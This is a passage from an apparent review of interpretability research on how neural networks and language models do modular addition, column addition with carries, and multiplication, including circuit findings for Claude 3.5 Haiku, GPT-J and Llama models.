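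Turning a clock hand once for each number resembles the recurrent method, and nothing in the lesson suggests the paired method. But Marchetti and colleagues construct the efficient solutions without proving that training finds them. They found partial evidence of the recurrent method in trained networks, while Li's results from language models support the paired method.

### Theory and the clock face as predictors

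For modular addition, the two sources of prediction compare as follows.

| Feature | Clock face | Theory | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the numbers | A circle | Circles | Circles |
| Frequency | 1 | Any, with equal chances | Varies with the starting weights |
| Number of frequencies | One | All, for the largest margin | A few in transformers, all in some simpler networks |
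| How the numbers combine | Turning a hand | Squares or similar functions of a sum | Products, absolute values or a mixture |

The clock metaphor and the theory both correctly predict circles because both use the symmetry of modular addition, in which moving *a* one place round moves the answer one place round, wherever you start. A clock face has this symmetry built in, and the theory derives the waves from it. Finding circles in a network is therefore not evidence that teaching metaphors predict better than mathematics, although a clock face is much easier to consult.

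Only the theory gives a reason to expect several frequencies, though it overestimates how many a transformer will use. Besides symmetry, the theory relies on the penalty on the weights, which favours neurons with one frequency each, and on the operations available in the architecture, which determine how the network can combine two numbers. A clock face contains no information about the penalty or the operations, so it cannot be used to distinguish a network that multiplies from one that takes absolute values.

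Most of the proofs apply only to tasks with exact symmetry. Gromov tried the function *n*³ + *nm*² + *m*, which mixes addition and multiplication, and accuracy on unseen examples never rose above 1%, even when the network trained on 90% of the table. Gromov could not say how to predict which functions a network will generalise. The proofs by Morwani and by He also assume training on complete tables, which leaves no unseen sums. None of the results about training covers a transformer like Nanda's.

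Theorists can sometimes derive a model's representations from symmetry in the training data instead of symmetry in the task. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They proved that word embeddings trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to musical chords and derives the circle of fifths, a diagram that music students also learn. These results predict how a model represents months or chords, but not how it calculates with them.

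Ordinary arithmetic is harder for the theory to explain. Edelman and colleagues point out that transformers trained on it do not, by default, learn an algorithm that works beyond the kind of examples they were trained on. They leave open whether the ideas that explain the success on modular addition can also explain this failure.

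## Column addition and long multiplication in small transformers

Ordinary addition lacks the symmetry that the theory of modular addition depends on, but nearly everyone has learned a method for it. Researchers have trained small transformers on numbers written digit by digit, as pupils see them. The input already separates the digits, so testing column addition as a prediction means checking whether the networks compute carries and whether they work through the columns in the order pupils do. The networks that reliably add numbers compute carries, but they mostly work through the columns in a different order. Networks that multiply four-digit numbers group the single-digit products by column of the answer, whereas pupils learn to write them in rows.

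### Why the first digit is hard

A pupil adding 445 and 555 starts with the units, where 5 + 5 = 10, so she writes 0 and carries 1. In the tens column she gets 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so she again writes 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds column works the same way. The answer is 1000, and each step needed only one column and one carry.

A language model usually writes from left to right, so when it adds 445 and 555, it has to produce the 1 in 1000 first. If the second number were 554, the answer would be 999, with no carries. The leading digit therefore depends on the units digits, and the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

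Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, describe the carry chain using three kinds of column. A column that adds up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. In random sums, only one column in ten adds up to 9, so a network that looks only three columns to the right would fail to find the source of a carry about once in a thousand digits, and would seem to have learned addition.

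*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a one-layer network that failed to pass a carry through a column whose digits sum to 9. It reached 99% accuracy by adding each column modulo 10 and including a carry only when the digits in the column to its right summed to 10 or more on their own. It answered 0901 to 555 + 446, which is 1001. The same rule gives 0900 for 445 + 555, which is 1000. In both cases, the tens receive a carry from the units, but the hundreds receive none because the tens digits alone sum to only 9.

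### Adding from left to right

Quirke and colleagues later trained deeper networks, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Some learned addition, some subtraction and some both. They looked for sums that early versions got wrong, then filled 60% of the training data with rare cases such as long chains of carries. Of 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because each training step used new questions and five-digit addition alone has ten billion possible questions.

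The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues derived from these networks gives each column a carry of 0, 1 or "uncertain", the last for columns that add up to 9. An uncertain column takes its value from the next column to the right. The units are never uncertain, since nothing can arrive from their right. For 445 + 555, this gives:

| Column | Sum modulo 10 | Carry from this column alone | Resolved carry | Answer digit |
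|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The resolved carry from the hundreds becomes the leading 1. Each of the other answer digits comes from adding its column's own sum to the resolved carry from the column on its right, so both 9s turn into 0s.

Several tests support this account. When Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of attention heads, the sums fell into three clusters, one for each kind of carry. They then searched automatically for parts that attend to the right digits, come in a workable order and cause the predicted errors when removed. They found the full set in all 27 accurate networks that can add; the other two accurate networks only subtract. In four networks, they also used patching to change only the carry that decided a digit, and no other digit changed.

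They also tested whether the parts they identified were enough on their own. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 parts and replaced the activity of the others with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts. It retained 62% in a stricter version of the test, so their description of the circuit is good but incomplete.

Quirke and colleagues conclude that the 29 accurate networks all use the same algorithm but implement it differently. Different heads do the same job in different networks, and many jobs have several heads, so removing one head often does little harm. Some networks also compute the simple carry, which the algorithm makes redundant. Networks for longer numbers resolve the carry later. But all 29 were trained on data rich in long chains, which may partly explain why they share an algorithm.

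Quirke and colleagues largely found the carries in this account rather than assuming an algorithm from the start. They discarded candidates that failed their tests, although their automated search could find only quantities they had told it to look for. The "uncertain" value has no counterpart in column addition, because a pupil who works from the right always has the carry by the time she needs it. Computer hardware designers do sort columns this way, so that an adding circuit does not have to wait for a carry to pass through every column in turn.

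### Carrying in four steps

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, started from the school method of column addition and divided it into four steps: add the digits in each column, check which totals reach 10, decide where a carried 1 is needed, and add it. Kruthoff trained two-layer transformers on three-digit sums with answers below 1000 and looked for the part of the network that performs each step. The main networks produce all three answer digits at once, so they do not write the digits in any order.

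Attention in the first layer brings together the two digits of each column. The first MLP then separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones, and identifies totals of exactly 9. In the second layer, attention moves information from each column to the one on its left, and the final MLP adds the carried 1. These steps follow roughly the order taught in school, but each applies to all the columns in parallel.

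Removing the final MLP made the network add like a pupil who forgets to carry. Digits that needed no carried 1 were still right at least 89% of the time, on average over six networks. Digits that needed one were right at most 14% of the time, and essentially all the errors were exactly 1 too low. When the most important head in the second layer was removed instead, the digits that needed a carried 1 remained right, but roughly half of the hundreds and tens digits that didn't need one came out 1 too high.

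Kruthoff assumed the steps taught in school and sorted the test sums by where carries occur, but the interventions could have contradicted that hypothesis. If the network had stored the answer for each combination of digits separately, there would be no reason for its errors to be exactly 1. One-layer networks, which never learned to add perfectly, showed no sign of grouping sums by whether they needed a carried 1. The main experiment barely tests long chains of carries, because with answers below 1000 a carry can pass through only one column that sums to 9. A four-digit network, where a carry can pass through two, gave similar results.

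The resemblance to column addition can also depend on how a network is trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers on two-digit addition, one of them trained to use few attention connections. This sparse network attended first to the two digits of a column and then to the carry, but only in sums that needed one. The ordinary network also gave the right answers, but its attention was spread over many tokens in a pattern that did not resemble column addition.

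### Reversing the digits

Many researchers train networks to write answers backwards, so that 1740 becomes 0471. The network can then use the digits it has already written to recover each carry. In 445 + 555, the tens digit of the answer is 0 although 4 + 5 is 9, so there must be a carry from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. The network needs only one column and the digit it has just written, much as a pupil does.

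Kim and No tested the effect of order with masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. They trained a two-layer network on 32-digit sums. When made to fill in the digits from right to left, it answered every test sum correctly, even when a carry had to pass through 28 or more columns. When it filled in whichever digit it gave the highest probability, it answered 99.2% of those long-carry sums correctly. Its errors were off by one in the digit just to the left of the columns the carry passed through, which the network had often filled in while most of those columns were still blank.

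Training that reinforced the network's preferred order lowered its accuracy in that order to 90.8% on the longest chains, though it still scored 100% from right to left. Another such method damaged the network, leaving it about 3% accurate in either order. Kim and No also tested LLaDA-8B, a large pretrained diffusion model, on 200 sums with chains of 28 columns. It got 8.5% wrong in its preferred order and none wrong from right to left. These networks therefore add more accurately in the school order, but they do not use it when they can select the order themselves.

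Networks may not learn the digits in the school order either. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last. Reversing the answers did not change this order, and it slowed learning overall. Written steps that split the numbers by place value did not produce the school order.

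Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the network can start learning from one input digit at a time. The units digit of the answer is equally likely to be any digit until all four units digits are known. To test whether learning the lower digits depends on learning the higher ones, they stopped training the network on the thousands digit. It then failed to learn the other three, with error rates close to the 90% expected from guessing.

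Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found the school order in sums of only two numbers. Their one-layer transformer, trained on five-digit addition, learned the units much faster than the other digits. They attribute this to the units needing no carry, and see a similarity to human learners, who master simple subtasks first. The number of addends may explain the disagreement, since two units digits are easier to combine than four. If so, the order of learning reflects what is easy in a particular dataset and is weak evidence of whether a network follows the school method.

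### Multiplication by rows and by columns

The school method for 27 × 35 uses one row for each digit of the multiplier. 27 × 5 is 135, 27 × 30 is 810, and together they make 945. The same answer can be worked out one column at a time:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 5 = 35 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Tens | 2 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 31 | 3 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
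| Hundreds | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Both methods use single-digit products and carries, but the tens total of 34 never appears in the rows written in the school method. If a network represents such totals, its algorithm is closer to the column method.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with all the digits in reverse order. With ordinary training on questions and answers, they got about 80% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full answers, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then made no progress on most of the middle digits, which depend on more products and larger carries. Failures like this one are specific to small networks and particular training set-ups, and don't show what current large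 models can do.

The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with *implicit chain of thought*. A chain of thought is the working a language model writes before its answer. In the implicit version, training examples include the working at first, and researchers gradually remove it. Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens from the start of the working at each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The network then had to do internally any work it had previously done in the written steps.

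The working followed the rows of the school method, with a subtotal after each new row. For 8331 × 5015, written here with the digits in their usual order, it began with 8331 × 5 = 41655, added 8331 × 10 = 83310, and gave a subtotal of 124965. But the trained network does not seem to follow these rows. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, and the position where it does so stores information about that pair. In the second layer, the network retrieves the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, these are hundreds with units, tens with tens, and units with hundreds, plus pairs from lower columns that affect the carry.

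Bai and colleagues call the stored pairs partial products, though a head produces a weighted sum of two digits' representations, which identifies the pair without giving its product. They also trained a probe to read the running sum, which is a column's products plus the incoming carry, such as the 34 in the example. The probe was far more accurate on this network than on the one trained ordinarily. Changing a digit in the question also affected the answer digits it should. The researchers did not use patching, so the evidence that the network uses the running sum is indirect.

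The training data was based on the steps of long multiplication taught in school, but researchers found that the network arranged the same products differently. Its arrangement resembles lattice multiplication, which some schools teach. A pupil writes each single-digit product in a cell of a grid and adds along the diagonals, which correspond to the columns of the answer. Someone predicting the network's method from its training examples would have expected it to work row by row, as in long multiplication.

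Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a network can learn to carry out written steps internally as they are gradually removed from its training. Their task is parity, deciding whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an even or odd number of −1s. The written steps combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs. Each layer of their simplified transformer takes over one level of this calculation, so the internal steps match the written ones. The proof doesn't cover multiplication, where Bai's network rearranged the steps.

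### Pentagons and rings

In the last layer of Bai's network, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. The even digits lie at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a parallel one, with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5. The pentagon gives the digit's remainder on division by 2 and the corner gives its remainder on division by 5, which together determine the digit, as in the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem. Six waves explain 99% of the variance in this layer, although that many would fit any ten values fairly well. The network with ordinary training had no such visible pattern.

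Kruthoff found a similar pentagon in a network that adds. Digits that differ by 5 shared a corner, and sums that needed a carried 1 were rotated by one corner relative to the rest. Column addition gives no reason to expect a pentagon. But the digit a pupil writes in each column is the total modulo 10, so a clock face with ten positions would have been a better guide to this part.

A ring can also hold the carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on four-digit multiplication with no written steps and the highest digit first. With a space between neighbouring digits, the best of three networks got 89% of answers right and the other two about 80%. Their one network without spaces got 1%. They suggest that a space gives the network a free position for working out the next digit, whereas without one the same position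 must also represent the previous digit.

At the spaces, the network represents the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30, as an angle on a ring. To test whether the network uses this representation, Satariyan and colleagues took calculations where the thousands column receives a carry of 10. They copied in activity from calculations where the carry was 5 and the column products were nearly always the same. Copying after the fifth layer changed the thousands digit to the one implied by a carry of 5 in 84% of cases. Because the products matched, the copied quantity could be the running sum instead of the carry itself. For two of the middle columns, the carry appeared first at the space for the next higher digit and later at its own.

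The digits in this network's embeddings also lie on a circle, in order from 0 to 9, as on an everyday clock. The networks for modular addition usually had no such order, probably because they didn't have to carry. Whether a column reaches 10 depends on the size of its digits, so a network that has to carry can't treat them as interchangeable labels.

The 89% also limits what we can conclude from the failure of Bai's ordinary networks. Spaces alone made most of the difference in Satariyan's experiments, without any exposure to a human method. Bai and colleagues overcame the failure in another way, by training the outputs of two attention heads to predict the running sum for each answer digit, alongside the usual training on answers. A two-layer network then reached 99% with no written steps. This shows that the running sum is useful to learn, but not that a network would find it unaided, because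 the researchers supplied it.

### Importing human strategies

Qiu and colleagues asked whether methods that help people also help transformers. They assumed that the network uses human subtasks, such as multiplying two digits, using a carry and passing a carry on, then tested this by removing attention heads. In a three-head network that multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit, removing one head raised the loss on products without carries to 5.6, while removing either of the others raised it to at most 0.6. Two different heads mattered most for the other subtasks. The heads specialise, as the assumed subtasks suggest, but this does not establish what each head computes.

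They then tried reversing the answer, writing out the steps and adding layers. They compare these changes to human strategies, with the extra layers standing in for greater cognitive capacity. The accuracies below are for problems in which both numbers have several digits.

| Changes to the one-layer network | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.2% |
| Reversed answer | 0% | 0% |
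| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Reversed answer and more layers | 99.9% | 30.1% |
| Reversed answer and written steps | 99.6% | Not tested |
| More layers and written steps | 99.3% | 100% |

Reversing the answer's digits helped the deeper network multiply but hurt its division, as the methods taught in school predict. Pupils start long multiplication with the units, but they start long division with the highest digit and pass remainders to the right. These orders come from the arithmetic, though, and would help any method that produces one digit at a time.

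Qiu and colleagues suggest that transformers may share cognitive processes with human learners. The accuracies are weak evidence for this, because writing out steps makes each prediction easier whatever happens inside the network. Their deeper network reached 99.9% with reversed answers and no written steps, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of Bai's twelve-layer network, which also used reversed digits. The two groups trained on different data with different settings, so neither result shows what transformers in general can learn.

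### When the written steps fail

In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained a six-layer network on ordinary text and then on worked examples of all four arithmetic operations. Kasliwal kept the written steps throughout, so the network's outputs show which step goes wrong. For 983 × 43, the network split the numbers by place value and got all six partial products right: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The network scored 11.2% on a test of 1,000 multiplications.

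The training format required the network to add all the partial products in a single step, whereas pupils add them column by column and write down the carries. Kasliwal proposes adding two numbers at a time but has not tested this. Bai's training examples already included a subtotal after each new row, which may be one reason they worked better.

Imitating the school routine more closely did help with division. In Kasliwal's first format, the network had to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it got 4% of the problems right even when training progressed from easy to hard operations. With digit-by-digit long division, it got 56% right on the same small test and 86.7% on a larger set of problems with single-digit divisors. With two-digit divisors, it got only 9.4% right. The network also lost the ability to divide later in training, when the data returned to addition and subtraction.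 Because the training text contained the school steps, the experiment did not test whether the network would find them on its own. Kasliwal did not examine the circuits, so we don't know how the network carries out each step, and trained each configuration only once.

### Longer numbers

Column addition works for numbers of any length because the pupil repeats the same step in every column. Kasliwal's network got more than 90% of sums with up to three digits right, but none of 486 four-digit sums. The tokenizer may partly explain this failure, since it often treats a three-digit number as one token but splits a four-digit number irregularly.

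Kruthoff's networks received every digit as its own token, but after training on three-digit sums they also failed on longer ones, getting only 10–15% of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data raised this to nearly 100%, and the resulting network used the same four steps. Kruthoff also followed one network through training without these extra sums. Around epoch 500, it had the parts needed for carrying in longer numbers, but by the end of training it had lost them and could add only three-digit numbers well.

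## How pretrained language models add two numbers

Large language models should be the neural networks most likely to use column addition, because their training text contains many explanations of it. A model that writes out its working can follow the steps in its output. Researchers have mostly studied a harder case, in which the model has to answer immediately and do any carrying internally. The models they examined do work in base ten, but they don't seem to add one column at a time from the right. They compute several partial descriptions of the answer in parallel, such as its approximate size and its last digit, which together determine the answer.

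### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for its MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers mapped how these features influenced one another on the way to the answer, then tested the map by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

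One path through the diagram deals with size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals with the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, describes a third path of intermediate precision.

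A pupil adding 36 and 59 gets the 9 in 95 by adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe has no carried 1, although Haiku's explanation includes one when someone asks how it got the answer. The circuit doesn't need one because its rough estimate of the sum is based on the size of the full numbers, so it already includes the extra ten from the units.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the paths are separate by reversing the activity of selected features. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly unaffected. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 fit this pattern less well, because Haiku answered 91, although 6 + 6 would have given a last digit of 2. Reversing the lookup feature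 for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the size estimate were left.

Pupils memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and Haiku seems to have memorised a similar table. Its architecture favours this whatever the training text contains. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs from those four digits would be high enough in total to activate it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so it could not pick out sums of 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that there must be an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and finding a property of their sum, which the lookup features provide in Haiku.

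The diagrams are simplified and incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. The method also does not explain why attention moves information from one token to another. The model could compute a carry in the part of the computation they did not capture, but the interventions show that the two captured paths affect the answer largely as the diagram predicts.

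### The same lookup feature in other texts

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One such text is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

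They also found the feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6. The earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. In a table of monthly costs that rise by $8,970, the feature was active after $26,880, where the next cost begins with 35. The researchers do not know how Haiku determines that it should add in such cases, or how it selects the numbers to add.

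These examples suggest that a model could learn part of the addition table without lessons in arithmetic, because the table helps it predict dates and figures in ordinary text. They also show that a model can use a sum as an intermediate step instead of giving it as the answer. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards answering 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and Haiku uses the 9 to reach 27.

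### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by examining how models represent numbers. They tested three open models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each number from 0 to 99 is a single token, so the models receive 36 as one symbol rather than as the digits 3 and 6.

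They propose that the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the Fourier features

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*T* is the period, the number of steps in a full turn. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle of period 10, and the line given by *a* distinguishes small numbers from large ones. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the whole set of nine. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activity pointed to periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

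They argue that the models then add with a form of the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

The circle of period 100 needs no separate step for the carry. To add 36 and 59, turning 36 hundredths of the circle and then another 59 hundredths gives 95 hundredths. In principle, this circle and the line would be enough to find the sum, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle. The circles with shorter periods place them further apart, as the extra circles do in Nanda's network.

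To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched it into sums with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, inserting the real activity raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and inserting the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose nine-dimensional summary of the activity raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the helix's result isn't due only to having nine adjustable terms.

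In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough for GPT-J to get 80% of the sums right. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values calculated from the helix preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

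This account leaves the remaining quarter unexplained. More importantly, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but their experiments show only the step's inputs and output. The helix for the sum was also a weaker fit in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They think this model may use other methods as well.

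Kantamneni and Tegmark used GPT-J's mistakes to test whether it carries digits as pupils are taught to. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or too low, which looks like a pupil's carrying error. If GPT-J had been forgetting to carry, the answers that were 10 too low should have come mainly from sums whose units make 10 or more, but such sums were not significantly more common among those answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the final conversion into an answer. For example, 85 and 105 have the same positions as 95 on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, so all three get a high score when the correct answer is 95.

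"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also suggests that a model may use circles as well as a line because adding with the line alone is too inaccurate. A line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly, but adding positions along it gave the right result less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

### A bag of heuristics

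Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had looked at the neurons and concluded instead that language models neither use a robust algorithm, "similar to children learning vertical addition", nor memorise sums. They tested all four arithmetic operations on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, again using numbers and answers that fit in one token.

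"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" identifies a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounts for 96% of performance, measured by the logit of the right answer when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages. Most of the computation happens in the MLPs in the second half of the model, where about 200 neurons per layer are enough for the arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. For example, one neuron that is active for 226 − 68 = 158 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, such as whether the first is even, and usually pass information on to later layers. Each neuron raises the logit of the right answer only slightly, but their effects add up, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

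Nikankin and colleagues defined types of heuristic from patterns they saw in the neurons' activity, then wrote a program to sort the neurons by type. It assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. The types describe the neurons well, but this doesn't test a prediction, because the researchers chose the types after looking at the activity. A neuron also needed to overlap with a type's pattern by only 60% to be assigned to it.

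The knockout experiments are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell by less. For each problem, the researchers then switched off only neurons from heuristics that should apply to its numbers and answer. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply.

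When one heuristic fails, the others often still produce the right answer. If the models used a single procedure such as column addition, a broken step should cause errors on every problem that needs it. This account also explains some of the errors. The problems Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the total support from these neurons for the right answer was slightly weaker.

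Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the model had first used a different method. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. In every copy, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

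### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts, which both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a heuristic by Nikankin's definition, and its activity is also a combination of waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to the peak of a wave with a longer period. Nikankin's account describes how the neurons respond, while the other describes the form in which the numbers reach them.

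Ameisen and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and their features for Haiku fit parts of each. The last-digit path is like a circle of period 10, and the estimate of size is like a range heuristic. But waves can't describe some important features in Haiku, which respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole as several heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program". The lookup feature for 6 and 9 might be the kind of step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, since a table of digit pairs is one way to add positions on a circle of ten. Nobody has shown that the models they studied work this way.

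Researchers still disagree about whether all this amounts to an algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as a general and reliable algorithm made of parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone but together determine the answer. Nikankin and colleagues reserve the word for something more robust, and point out that the heuristics do not generalise perfectly. Zhong's and McCracken's groups disagreed on the same question about modular addition, and it does not affect either account of carrying.

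The helix may also be less important in newer models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, searched for directions in a model's activity where swapping values between two sums swaps their answers. In Llama3.1-8B, the eleven directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the effect. In Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google, they recovered only 23%, so most of what controls the answer in Gemma has some other form.

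### What periods of 2, 5 and 10 show

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that representing numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10 doesn't prove a model has learned anything about last digits. The paper reports peaks at these periods in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including several that are not transformers. Older word embeddings such as GloVe, which were never meant for arithmetic, have the same peaks. So does a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

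Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer with 300 million weights. It scored at chance for an LSTM trained on the same data, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

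A peak at period 10 means that the average position of, say, the numbers ending in 3 differs from that of the numbers ending in 7. But the numbers within each group can be so scattered that the groups overlap, and then a linear probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

They also changed the training text to find out where the readable digits come from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they moved numbers into the wrong surrounding text, the score was 29. With the right text, it was 45 when each passage had only one number and 77 when it had up to eight. A model therefore learns about last digits from both the words around a number and other numbers nearby.

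This weakens any argument that relies on the peaks alone. It weakens Kantamneni and Tegmark's account less, because their patching experiments showed that changing the models' internal activations changes their answers, which even a successful probe would not have shown.

The periods come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits split into three-digit tokens. The sum in each answer token therefore wraps round at 1000, and a probe could read the last digit from the learned embeddings almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing wrapped round, and the results depended on the training method and the random starting weights. In base 15, the probes could read remainders only on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

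### Looking one digit ahead

Quirke's one-layer network computed each carry from the next column alone. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that the pretrained models Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B do the same when they write a sum from left to right.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13, so the answer begins with 4 whatever the units digits are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the answer begins with 4 if the units carry and 3 if they don't. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits cannot determine which.

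Baeumel and colleagues turn this into a rule for sums of any number of terms. If *t* is the total of the next column and *c* is the largest carry that could reach it, the carry out of that column is between *t*/10 and (*t* + *c*)/10, both rounded down. When the two values differ, the model picks one at random. With two numbers, *c* is 1 and only a total of 9 is ambiguous. With four numbers, *c* is 3 and the ambiguous totals are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, for example, the tens digits add up to 28, so under this rule the carry could be 2 or 3 and the model's first digit could be 8 or 9.

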